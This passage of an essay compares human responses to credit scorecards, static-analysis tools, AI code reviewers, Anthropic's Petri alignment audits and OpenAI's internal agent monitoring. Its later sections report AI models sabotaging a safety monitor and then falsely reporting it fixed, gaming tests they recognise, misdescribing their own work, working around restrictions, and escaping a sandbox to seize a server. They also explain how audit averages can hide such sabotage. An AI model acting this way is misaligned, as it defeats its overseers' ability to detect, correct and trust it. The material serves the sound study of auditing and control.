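A scorecard can also widen gaps between groups. *The Influence of Bureau Scores, Customized Scores, and Judgmental Review* compared methods on 2,266 applications for home improvement loans from 1996. A custom scorecard produced a larger gap in refusals between high-income applicants and those with low or moderate incomes than either a bureau score or a model of human judgment did. The study covered one lender in one metropolitan area, and the gap may partly reflect real differences in risk. Freddie Mac's results suggest the opposite. Still, the risk of wider gaps made it reasonable for legislators to refuse to exempt scoring from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It is a much weaker argument for relying on loan officers, whose own past decisions had shaped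 the data.

The case for the officer's judgment is stronger when applicants have thin credit files, meaning little or no borrowing history. On the 1977 card, an applicant with no rating at the credit bureau got 5 points, compared with 16 for a clean record. Someone who had repaid loans abroad for twenty years would score the same on that question as someone who had never borrowed. An officer who has seen the foreign bank's letters has relevant information that the card leaves out, like the cinema-goer's broken leg. It makes sense to send such applicants to a person, but this doesn't justify giving up scoring for everyone else.

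The 2008 mortgage crisis exposed a more serious weakness. INFORMS (2011) carried a comment that scoring models are generally better than human judgment but rely on recent patterns of behaviour continuing. In the boom, borrowers who used most of their credit limit tended to be bad at managing money. When the downturn began, careful business managers also used more credit to keep paying their suppliers as revenues fell, so heavy credit use became a less reliable sign of bad management.

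Suppose a slump cuts the odds of repayment in every group in the worked example to a quarter of what the scorecard predicts. A lender with a cutoff of 220 expected 14 defaults from its 414 loans and a profit of $11,400. It now gets about 50 defaults and loses about $23,000. The score still ranks borrowers correctly, as Illinois's outdated parole table may have done, but the lender can still go bankrupt because the scorecard underestimates how many will default. Lenders using the same scores and similar models were all wrong at the same time, whereas many loan officers working separately would make different mistakes, some of which would cancel out.

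Selling loans also weakened the incentive that had made scoring work. In *From New Deal institutions to capital markets*, Poon (2009) traces the role of commercial credit scores in creating subprime mortgage finance, which lends to people with poor credit records. A lender that sold such a loan passed on much of the risk. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) found that as lenders sold more of their loans, models fitted to earlier data increasingly underestimated defaults. The errors were worst for borrowers about whom unrecorded information mattered most, which suggests that lenders had stopped collecting it.

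A credit manager who insisted on checking incomes in 2006 would have been right, regardless of the applicant's credit score. But there is little sign that loan officers as a group resisted the lending boom, and many earned a commission on each loan. A log of overrides would not have given much warning either, since the models had approved many of the loans that failed.

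## Software engineers and automated bug warnings

Unlike loan officers, whose employers could order them to use a score, software engineers can usually ignore the programs that look for mistakes in their code, and for years many of them did. The best studied of these programs are static analysis tools, which read code without running it and warn of likely bugs. For instance, an app that looks up a customer and then reads the customer's address may crash when the lookup finds nobody. A static analysis tool can spot that possibility before any customer encounters the crash. Engineers' reactions to such warnings matter here because many staff at AI companies are software engineers.

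### Twenty developers

In 2013 Johnson, Song and colleagues, in *Why Don’t Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, reported interviews with 20 developers. Sixteen were professionals at a large company, and four were graduate students who had worked in industry. All 20 thought the tools were beneficial, but most also had complaints:

| Subject | Developers with praise | Developers with complaints |
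|---|---|---|
| Understanding the warnings | 10 | 19 |
| Changing the settings | 3 | 17 |
| Fit with daily work | 7 | 15 |
| Output, including false or excessive warnings | 7 | 14 |
| Support for teamwork | 7 | 9 |

More of the developers complained about unclear warnings than about false ones, which are the usual explanation for why developers avoid these tools. They couldn't tell what a warning meant or what to do about it. One recalled scrolling through a long list that seemed like "a bunch of junk to sift through". Another said, "If it disrupts your flow, you're not gonna use it", and some disliked having to leave the window where they wrote code or wait for a slow analysis to finish.

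Few of the complaints suggest hostility to automation. One developer had to repair faulty automatic changes and now preferred to make such changes himself, like the students who dropped a model after seeing it make mistakes. But most developers wanted the tools to do more, such as propose a fix and preview it. The interviews can't reveal much about pride, because people rarely admit to an interviewer that they resent being corrected. They also can't explain why some developers never try the tools, since everyone interviewed had used one.

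### Same analysis, different delivery

Facebook came close to running an experiment on the question. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes how the company introduced Infer, a tool that can follow a possible crash through many steps of code. At first, Infer ran every night on all the code for Facebook's Android app and produced a list of problems. The Infer team reviewed the list by hand and assigned 20 to 30 problems to the engineers who seemed best able to fix them. The team believed that fewer than one in five warnings was false, yet engineers fixed almost none of the reported problems.

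The team then moved Infer into code review, where colleagues check a proposed change before it is added to the shared code. Infer examined each change, usually within about 15 minutes, and posted its warnings alongside the human reviewers' comments. The fix rate rose to more than 70 percent, although the analysis and the share of false warnings had not changed.

Facebook's engineers gave two reasons why bug warnings work better during code review than on old code. An engineer who receives a warning about old code must put aside the current task and remember how the code works, whereas during review the code is still fresh in mind. A warning about a new change also nearly always reaches the right person, while the person responsible for an old bug may have left the company.

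The comparison is imperfect because the nightly list covered old code, whose bugs had already survived testing and everyday use, while the comments in code review covered only new problems. In a survey at Google, engineers considered 74 percent of problems "real" when a tool caught them as the code was being written, but only 21 percent when it found them in code already in the shared collection. Facebook's engineers may therefore have ignored the list partly because its bugs mattered less. Even so, a general distrust of the tool can't explain why the same engineers ignored its warnings in one setting and acted on most of them in another.

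### The effective false positive

The survey comes from *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018), which also describes three failed attempts to get engineers to use an analysis tool called FindBugs. In 2006 Google put the tool's nightly results on a web page, but few engineers visited it. In May 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings. They filed bug reports for 1,746 but fixed only 640. Many of the bugs were real but too minor to be worth fixing.

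The third attempt showed warnings during code review, as Facebook later did, but good timing alone was not enough and the attempt failed. Engineers lost confidence because too many warnings seemed useless, and because colleagues with different settings saw different warnings for the same code.

Google measures error differently for its later tools, counting any warning the developer chooses not to act on as an "effective false positive", even if the warning was correct. A warning about a real bug counts if the developer doesn't understand it and leaves the code alone, but a mistaken warning that prompts a useful change doesn't count. Google's example is a check for an ambiguously named command that programmers often use by mistake. Even a programmer who used it correctly can make the code clearer by switching to a command with a more explicit name.

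Google allows fewer effective false positives from more disruptive warnings. Checks in the compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can execute, can stop an engineer's work completely, so Google allows them none. Checks that comment during code review may have up to 10 percent, a limit that Sadowski and colleagues admit was somewhat arbitrary at first.

Engineers enforce the limit by clicking buttons. A reviewer who agrees with a warning can click "Please fix", and a reviewer or code author who dislikes it can click "Not useful". In early 2018, engineers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times a day. If "Not useful" clicks exceed 10 percent for a tool, the team that runs the system switches the tool off until the tool's author improves it. This measure is more lenient than the definition because it misses warnings that engineers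 ignore without clicking.

Engineers throughout the company can also write the checks. By January 2018, people outside the central team had contributed 125 of the 146 analysis tools in the code review system. Many wrote a check after struggling with the kind of bug it catches, so they knew which mistakes wasted their colleagues' time.

### Correct warnings that engineers reject

One of Google's checks covered a command for inserting values into a message. The command accepted only one type of placeholder, but engineers often tried others. About once a week, somebody clicked "Not useful" and reported that the check was wrong, although it was right every time. The complaints stopped after the team rewrote the warning to state which placeholder the command accepted.

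Rewording a warning won't always work. The makers of Coverity, a commercial analysis tool, found that developers dismissed real bugs as false when they didn't understand them. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2019), a summary of their experience, reports that the company therefore avoided analyses that were hard to explain. This kept customers happy, but it meant giving up bugs that only a complicated analysis could find.

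Removing unpopular checks has the same drawback, because a check that annoys engineers may also be catching serious bugs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, who built an AI code reviewer for OpenAI, give a formula for deciding whether a warning is worth showing. In simplified notation, it is

value = p × S − V − (1 − p) × F

where p is the chance that the warning is correct, S is what a correct warning saves, V is the cost of checking it, and F is the harm done by a false alarm. Suppose, with invented figures, that checking takes ten minutes and a false alarm costs another ten in lost patience. A warning about a confusing name that is right 95 percent of the time and saves five minutes has a value of about minus six minutes. A warning about a security hole that is right only 20 percent of the time but saves 100 hours is worth nearly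 20 hours. A 10 percent limit on false warnings would keep the first and remove the second.

The loss is also hard to see, because engineers can complain at once about a useless warning but not about one that never appeared. Facebook looked for such cases by comparing the findings of its security tool, Zoncolan, with bugs that outsiders reported or that caused trouble later. The company found about 11 bugs that Zoncolan should have caught but missed.

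Zoncolan also shows how a company can keep uncertain warnings without burdening its engineers with them. It sends the most reliable warnings to the engineer who wrote the code and less certain ones to a security specialist on duty. The rest go into a list that security staff search when they review a project. Specialists can tolerate more false alarms because looking for security holes is their job. Over six months, this arrangement prevented 211 severe problems during code review and uncovered 122 in existing code. Google has a milder version, in which each project chooses from about 70 optional checks.

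### Distrust, craft or cost

Some of Google's experience looks like algorithm aversion. Engineers lost confidence in FindBugs after seeing poor warnings, and Sadowski and colleagues say that Google's developers have a strong bias towards ignoring static analysis and that any false alarm gives them an excuse to do so. But the bias wasn't permanent. As the newer tools proved useful, engineers asked to see their results in more places, and some teams wanted particular checks to block a change.

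Engineers at Google showed little sign of defending their craft. When the company sent developers automatic corrections to their existing code and surveyed them, 57 percent were happy to have received one, 41 percent were neutral and only 2 percent were negative. But this is a weak test of the turf explanation, because managers generally did not require engineers to use the tools, and the engineers wrote most of the checks and could get a bad one switched off. Anesthesiologists had no such power over Sedasys. The same engineers might react very differently to a tool that outsiders designed and managers imposed.

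Effort and timing explain the most, including the jump in Facebook's fix rate and most of the complaints that Johnson and colleagues heard. They also explain why engineers welcomed a Facebook tool that finds clashes between tasks running at the same time, even though they fixed only about half of what it reported. These clashes are very hard to find by hand, and a team about to rewrite part of the Android app asked for the tool a year before its planned launch.

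Ignoring a warning can be sensible for an engineer but bad for the company. The engineer spends ten minutes checking the warning, while the company and its users suffer most of the harm if the bug is real. Showing warnings at a better time makes them easier to check, but it doesn't make the engineer bear more of that harm. A company may need to require engineers to respond to warnings about rare but very serious bugs.

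### Comments from AI reviewers

Language models now review code too and can comment on problems that no one has written a rule for. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) studied projects that had adopted AI reviewers and found that AI agents took part in 76 percent of pull requests (proposed code changes) in one group of projects and 93 percent in another.

Early AI reviewers had little influence. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) found that developers acted on between 0.9 and 19.2 percent of comments from four popular tools, compared with 60 percent of human reviewers' comments in the same projects. Tools that commented on specific lines did better than those that commented on a whole file and left the developer to locate the problem.

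*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in 300 open-source projects, using data up to November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6 percent of the code that AI agents suggested and 56.5 percent of the code that humans suggested. Some of this gap may reflect authority, because a human reviewer can often hold up a change until its author responds. But quality clearly matters too. In a sample of 383 rejected AI suggestions, 29 percent were incorrect and 16 percent were unnecessary. In another 24 percent, the developer fixed the problem in a different way, so the adoption rate understates the agents' influence. Developers rejected only 10 percent because they preferred another approach or style.

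Results depend heavily on what researchers count. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, examined 54,713 AI comments and found that developers had marked 73 percent of GitHub Copilot's comments as resolved, compared with 67 percent of Cursor's and 55 percent of those from OpenAI's Codex. Marking a comment as resolved takes one click and doesn't prove that anyone changed the code.

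Cynthia and colleagues also read 470 discussions of comments that remained unresolved. In 112 of them the developer explained that the design was intentional, often because of a requirement that the AI couldn't see, and in 67 the AI was wrong. In 114 the developer had accepted the comment without marking it as resolved. Developers dismissed only 11 as worthless, including the one that gave the paper its title. Personal or team preference also accounted for 11, all from the projects' more experienced developers, which faintly suggests pride in craft. But only about 7 percent of the unresolved comments received any reply, so most people who ignored a comment gave no reason.

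AI companies report more success with their own engineers. At OpenAI, AI reviews every internal pull request, and engineers change their code after 52.7 percent of its comments. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a reviewer that runs on nearly every pull request in the company. The share of pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 percent, and engineers marked fewer than 1 percent of the findings as incorrect. Both companies sell these reviewers, so they benefit from good figures. But Datadog, a software company, had a similar experience. Its engineers had ignored earlier AI reviewers as shallow or noisy, but according to OpenAI, many of them found Codex's comments worth reading. If so, their resistance faded when the tool improved, which is consistent with poor tools having caused it.

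A low rate of complaints doesn't prove that the findings are right, because an engineer may ignore a comment without marking it. Even an expert can misjudge a comment. In a talk about OpenAI's reviewer, Trębacz recalled thinking that a comment on her own code was wrong, then discovering after an hour of work that it was right. An engineer with less time would have dismissed it, and Google's measure would have counted it as an effective false positive.

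Trębacz also said that some engineers had begun to rely on the reviewer to check whether code was safe. That is risky because OpenAI chose to let its reviewer miss some real bugs in return for fewer false alarms. Engineers trust its comments more as a result, but a lack of comments is weaker evidence that the code is sound.

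## Automated alignment audits at Anthropic and beyond

An automated audit that finds nothing wrong with an AI model may have missed a flaw, such as a tendency to deceive users or sabotage its developers' work. Researchers call the effort to prevent such behaviour alignment. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has released its main auditing tool to the public and has tested how well such tools find known flaws. The specialists who rely on these audits largely built them, unlike the anesthesiologists who faced Sedasys.

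### From a written idea to a score

Anthropic's tool is called Petri. An audit begins with a seed instruction, a short description in ordinary English of what a researcher wants to test. One built-in seed tests whether the model flatters a user who is having a manic episode. The audit uses three AI models. The target is the model under test, the auditor plays everyone and everything the target deals with, and the judge scores the transcript afterwards.

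With that seed, a run might go as follows (the details are invented). The auditor writes standing instructions that make the target a household budgeting assistant. Then, writing as a user, it mentions three nights without sleep and a plan to sell the house to fund a perpetual motion machine. If the target tries to look up the value of the house, the auditor makes up the search result. If the target urges the user to see a doctor, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try a less alarming message. By default, the run continues for up to 30 turns.

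The judge then gives scores from 1 to 10 and cites the messages that support each one. The tool's current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, lists 38 built-in scales, including ones for flattery and for signs that the target recognized the test. Because the auditor can rewind the conversation, an audit shows how badly a persistent questioner can get the target to behave, not how often the target misbehaves with ordinary users.

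When Anthropic released Petri in October 2025, it tried the tool on 14 leading models with 111 seed instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score for overall misaligned behaviour, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5, although Sonnet's tendency to speculate about whether it was being tested complicated the comparison. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) increased the number of seeds to 181. Each target model went through all of them twice, once with an Anthropic model as auditor and once with an OpenAI model. Three judge models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, then scored each target's 362 transcripts.

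Testing an idea takes a researcher only minutes of hands-on work, which makes it practical to vary a scenario and see what changes. In one series of tests, Anthropic hid evidence of wrongdoing among files that the target model had to summarize for a fictional company. Some models tried to report the company, sometimes even when the supposed wrongdoing was putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean. They tried this much less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act alone.

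### Models with planted flaws

Nobody knows everything that is wrong with a real model, so a researcher can't simply check an audit against the truth. Anthropic's solution is to train a model to have a particular flaw and see whether an auditor can find it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) tested three AI agents in this way:

| Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
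| Investigator | Discover the hidden goal of a model trained to keep it secret | 13% of single attempts, 42% with pooled attempts |
| Test builder | Write a test that separates models with a named flaw from models without it | 88% of attempts |
| Red-teaming agent | Find planted behaviours without knowing what to look for | 7 of 10 behaviours |

The investigator often fixated on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many copies and had another layer of the system combine their findings. If ten copies each had an independent 13 percent chance of success, at least one would find the goal 75 percent of the time. Pooling helps less than that, because something must still pick out the right answer from the wrong ones. The red-teaming agent, an ancestor of Petri, found its seven behaviours by producing many suspicious transcripts for a person to review. In one session, the agent began to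 display the planted quirk itself.

A larger set of tests gave weaker results. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess when asked. An investigator agent that could only converse with the models identified the behaviour about 37 percent of the time, even with up to ten guesses. With the best additional tools, the rate rose above 50 percent. Flattery was easy to find because it appeared in nearly every reply. One of the models that were harder to audit gave relentlessly positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but behaved normally with everybody else, so an agent that never posed as an Anthropic researcher would see only normal behaviour.

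Some tools that reliably turned up evidence on their own did little to improve the agent's results. The agent often used a good tool only five or ten times before going back to ordinary conversation. It also followed false leads, and sometimes found decisive evidence but dismissed it as a quirk. Radiologists who saw an accurate algorithm's predictions similarly struggled to use them to improve their diagnoses. An AI agent has no career to protect, so its failure to benefit from a good tool suggests that similar failures in people need not come from wounded pride or a threat to their jobs.

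### Three saboteurs and one reader

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) reports a test of the whole procedure that Anthropic uses to audit a model before release, including the person who interprets the results. The researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, but did not train them to hide it, and used two harmless versions of Sonnet for comparison. When one of the saboteurs was given a safety monitor that kept crashing and had to repair it, the model emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs so that it would no longer detect anything, then said the problem was fixed.

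Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to say which models were saboteurs, and got all five right. Bowman was more than 97 percent sure about the saboteurs and put the chance that each harmless model was a saboteur below 50 percent.

Petri's overall report and average scores pointed to only one of the saboteurs. Petri had found clear evidence on the other two, including written statements of intent to sabotage, and had almost always scored those transcripts correctly. But the averages hid this evidence. If 20 transcripts out of 2,000 show sabotage and score 9, while the rest score 2, the average is 2.07, which looks just like a harmless model's score. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

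Part of this human contribution could become a fixed rule. Grove and Meehl would probably suggest that the program report its worst transcripts as well as the average. Other parts would be harder to write as rules. One of the harmless models had given a plainly false report while acting as a monitor, and Bowman had to decide whether that was sabotage or unreliability. Bowman looked for further examples, could not confirm any, and kept the estimated chance of sabotage below one half.

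Bowman could not have done it without the software either, because two hours allows less than four seconds per transcript. The test is therefore good evidence for combining the two, at least when a model does not try to hide what it is doing. It is weak evidence of how often the combination would succeed, since finding all three saboteurs is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37 percent, and two correct clearances are compatible with a false positive rate of nearly 80 percent.

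Whether a human reader was needed also depended on which model the saboteurs were compared with. All five models behaved more erratically than the released version of Sonnet 4.5, so the researchers could have identified all three saboteurs from the scores alone if they had used that version for comparison. Treutlein and colleagues expect a model whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to catch. An auditor would have to notice that the model's work was slightly worse than it should be over many tasks, and Anthropic has not seen its auditing agents do this effectively.

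### Who uses the audits

Anthropic used auditing agents to help assess the Claude 4 models in 2025, and it says Petri has been part of the assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The audits have grown in scale, and *Automated Behavioral Audit*, part of a public summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes 2,300 sessions for each model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios.

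Other organizations have adopted the tools too. The UK government's AI Security Institute used an early version of Petri in its tests of Sonnet 4.5, and later made Petri a major part of how it checks whether models would sabotage AI research. In a 2025 exercise with OpenAI, Anthropic adapted its auditing agents to compare models from different developers. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, lists adversarial auditing as one of the company's three approaches, along with fixed sets of tests and monitoring during training and deployment.

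Anthropic has since given up control of Petri's development. In May 2026, it handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that specializes in AI evaluation (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic said it did this because people across the industry would find results more credible if they came from a tool independent of any AI company. Meridian now develops Petri with staff of the UK institute.

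Most lenders rejected credit scorecards for more than a decade, whereas automated audits became routine at Anthropic within about a year. The audits replaced tedious manual work. Before Petri, a researcher who wanted to know whether a model would blackmail somebody to avoid replacement had to invent a company, write its emails, build simulated software, run the model and read the results. New models were also arriving faster than researchers could examine them by hand. Researchers still interpreted the results of the automated audits, much as oncologists still approved the outlines that the radiotherapy software drew.

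### What a score means, and who decides

A model's Petri score depends on how many of the seeds tempt it into bad behaviour, which Anthropic calls largely arbitrary. A company could double a model's score for deception by adding more seeds that invite lying. A Petri score therefore has no fixed meaning, unlike a credit score, which stands for known odds of repayment. Petri scores are useful for comparing models on the same seeds, but no particular score shows that a model is safe to release.

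Researchers must also decide what counts as bad behaviour, and they write those decisions into the judge's instructions. Anthropic considers it generally inappropriate for current models to report wrongdoing to outsiders without permission, because the models often misunderstand what they see. A critic of corporate secrecy might score a transcript of such a report more favourably than Anthropic would. A reader who sees only the final chart may not realize that the score reflects a choice of values.

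A model can score well on the right behaviour and still be unsafe. According to Section 4a of the summary, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as by far its "best-aligned" model yet and also as probably its riskiest in terms of alignment. Both can be true. If a new model takes harmful actions half as often as its predecessor but does ten times as much damage each time, the expected damage is five times as large. An audit can help estimate how often a model causes harm, but the amount of damage depends on what the model can do and what people let it do.

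Anthropic's own alignment researchers choose the scenarios, read the transcripts and write the conclusions. In Abbott's terms, they have delegated the routine work and kept jurisdiction over the diagnosis. The transfer to Meridian Labs does not change this, because a company can run independent software and still decide alone what the results mean. OpenAI has gone a little further. It agreed to let the research group Transluce review its internal alignment evaluations for six weeks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

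### Distrust and overconfidence

Two cases, each involving one person, show that a researcher can err by trusting an audit tool too much or too little. In the saboteur test, a researcher who trusted Petri's overall report would have cleared two of the three saboteurs, so Bowman was right to read further.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post by the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), describes the opposite mistake, wrongly trusting one's own judgment over an algorithm's. An automated grader had marked some of Claude Fable 5.2's work as cheating. After skimming the transcripts, peralice found the model's account of its work convincing and suspected that the grader had a bug. On checking more closely, peralice found that the model had misdescribed its own code and the grader was right.

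These cases can't show how often researchers dismiss a true audit finding or accept a false one. The saboteur test and AuditBench measured whether an auditor found the flaw, but neither tested how a group of researchers would judge the same audit report. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run with models that have planted flaws. The researchers could record their opinions before and after reading a report, as in the experiments with radiologists, and half of the reports could contain a known error.

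Anthropic's model reports suggest how its researchers want others to read the audits. The company presents the audit alongside comments from staff who have tried the model, monitoring of internal use and a review of training data. It also discusses behaviour that might make the assessment unreliable, and has published Claude's own review of an assessment. In September 2026 it reported that Mythos 5.1 had done slightly worse than another Claude model on the automated audit. Anthropic seems neither to reject the audits nor to trust them blindly, but readers can't tell from a published report how closely anyone read the transcripts when a release was a few days away.

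The insistence on a human reader may be partly a defence of jurisdiction, since Treutlein and colleagues, who include Bowman, had an interest in concluding that audits still require people like him. But their reason can be checked, because it rests on the failure of Petri's overall report to identify two saboteurs. They also volunteered that the software would have succeeded alone against an ordinary Claude model, which would be an odd admission if they were mainly protecting their profession's work.

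Anthropic has published results even less comfortable for human researchers from a later project, in which Claude devised training methods to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour. For deception, Claude's methods closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score on average, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed 20 percent. The comparison favoured Claude, because it could test and revise its ideas more than 150 times in a single run, while the researchers could not revise theirs. A company may be happier than its employees to learn that software can do their work.

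Overconfidence seems the greater danger at the moment. The number of transcripts can grow much faster than the time people have to read them. A researcher who spends three minutes on each transcript will read 40 in two hours, or about 2 percent of the 2,100 in the saboteur test. The rest of the assessment depends on the judge's scores. A reassuring audit summary could discourage close reading, as the software's false all-clears did in the mammography experiments.

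### When the target recognizes the test

A model that recognizes an audit may behave better than it would in real use. In one audit, the auditor posed as an employee and demanded that one of the saboteurs release another AI model without authorization. Before refusing, the saboteur considered in its written reasoning whether the situation was a test and noted that a refusal might earn it more freedom for sabotage later. A judge that saw only the refusal would have scored it as good behaviour.

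AI models are increasingly able to recognize when they are being tested. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones. Researchers usually measure this by counting how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning, but Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 did not always mention it when it recognized a test. A low count is therefore only partial evidence that a model rarely recognizes tests.

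Petri 2.0 addresses the problem with a filter that sends implausible messages back to the auditor to rewrite before the target sees them. Anthropic also rewrote the seeds, adding realistic names and background and making the temptations less obvious. These changes reduced spoken awareness of being tested in Claude models by a median of 47 percent. But some targets then overlooked the temptations, so they seemed to take fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. More realistic audits may therefore make targets look better behaved than they are. A later add-on to Petri runs the target with the same instructions and surrounding software it has in real use.

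A model that knows it is being tested can do worse if it misjudges what the test is for. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged what the test was about. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a warning it would normally obey. Telling models only that they were in a test did not change their performance significantly, but telling them the right purpose improved it substantially, and telling them a wrong one made it substantially worse.

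This finding and peralice's results may describe the same effect, although they seem to conflict. When the prompt included a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the earlier Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57 to 53 percent. But the line also said that the benchmark "measures agent behaviour", which strongly hints at its purpose and could explain the apparent conflict. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

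Test recognition can bias an audit in either direction, so researchers can't correct for it by assuming that every model is a little worse than it looks. It also doesn't justify ignoring audits. If a model lies to a user in a simulated conversation, researchers still need to explain it. But a clean result deserves much less weight if the model often guesses the purpose of its tests.

### Judges with the same blind spots

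AI judges may be too lenient towards models like themselves. Anthropic tested this by telling Claude models that Claude had written a transcript and checking whether they scored it higher. *Section 4b* of the Mythos Preview summary reports that the older Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, while Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 raised their scores by less than 0.2 points out of 10.

That result is reassuring about favouritism but is little evidence about shared blind spots. An impartial judge can still miss a subtle security hole because it has the same gap in its knowledge as the model that wrote the code. Using judges from three companies should help, but how much depends on whether they miss the same things. If each independently misses 20 percent of serious problems, all three will miss less than 1 percent of them, but if they learned from similar text and have identical gaps, all three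 will miss the same 20 percent. Testing the judges on planted flaws could show which case is closer to the truth, as long as some of those flaws were not suggested by any AI model.

### No equivalent of a parole violation

Parole researchers could check a score against who later broke parole, but audit researchers can check their results only against planted flaws, which Anthropic acknowledges are artificial. Flaws planted through training can be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and in AuditBench the training method greatly affected how often the agent succeeded. A 37 percent success rate on planted flaws could therefore correspond to a much higher or lower rate on real ones.

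Without a right answer, it is also impossible to tell whether a researcher who overrules an audit is showing algorithm aversion or good judgment. The scores are easier to corrupt too, because a company could raise them by training its models to do well on Petri's public seeds, whether or not the models behaved better elsewhere. In the project where Claude devised training methods, Anthropic kept Petri out of the training loop and used it as a separate check. The methods passed, but Anthropic cautions that such tests are "only proxies for real-world misalignment".

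Real use later provides some right answers against which to check an audit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Anthropic gave the model a new 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use, and that the most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) similarly reports that internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI suspended access and turned the failures into new tests.

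These failures resemble the interval cancers in the Swedish screening trial. A company could count them the same way, by checking after every serious incident in real use whether the audit had produced anything similar and whether somebody had read that transcript. If the audit never produced the behaviour, the company needs better scenarios. If it did and the judge gave it a low score, the judge needs improvement. If the transcript had a high score and nobody opened it, the fault lies with the people reading the results. The count would still omit any misbehaviour that nobody noticed, so its accuracy would depend on how well the company monitors its models in use.

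## Monitoring AI agents inside OpenAI

In March 2026, OpenAI published figures on an internal monitor that reads the work of the AI coding agents its staff use. Four months later, OpenAI models broke out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was not running the monitor on that test. But employees had seen warning signs as early as May, so the missing monitor explains only part of the failure.

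### The monitor in March

IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a system that reviews each agent session after it ends for behaviour that conflicts with what the user wanted or with the company's security rules. OpenAI built it on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most capable models at the time. The monitor reads everything the agent saw and did, including its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

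Suppose an employee asks an agent to speed up a program, and the agent lacks permission to open a file. If its reasoning contains a plan to get the file some other way, the monitor can flag the session even though the finished code looks fine. Human reviewers then examine the suspicious sessions. OpenAI said the more serious ones reached reviewers within 30 minutes.

OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic. The remainder came mostly from unusual or local setups. Coverage therefore seems to depend more on whether somebody has connected the monitor to each place where agents run than on the cost of reading a few more sessions.

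Over five months, the monitor scanned tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest severity. That is about seven alerts a day, few enough for a small team to review properly. In the misbehaviour OpenAI described, agents mostly worked around restrictions that kept them from finishing a task. Some tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI had found no sabotage or long-term scheming.

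Someone still has to judge how serious a session is. In one session, after an automated script had asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, the agent began telling its "user" to delete files. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion, while some outside readers thought the agent was trying to make the requests stop. The absence of top-severity alerts depends partly on judgments like this one.

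OpenAI also compared the monitor's flags with reports from its own employees. The monitor had flagged every problem that employees reported, and others that they had not. This is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, and those problems may also be easier for a monitor to detect. Even if the reported problems were typical, catching all of them would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74 percent if there were only ten (an invented figure).

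### Warnings in May, June and July

The models that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, a set of isolated virtual computers, without the safeguards on its customers' models, to measure everything the models could do. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. The agents rarely gave up, and some went looking for answers outside the sandbox. They also left messages for one another on an internal server, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately.

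OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report that OpenAI published with it give the following sequence.

| Date | Warning | Who saw it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | An internal team | The information did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident |
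| 27 June | Suspicious scanning of the research network | On-call responders, after an alert from a security tool | Traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Signs that somebody had taken administrator-level control of the server | Incident responders, after an outage and an alert | Took the server offline, closed the known weaknesses and rebuilt it |

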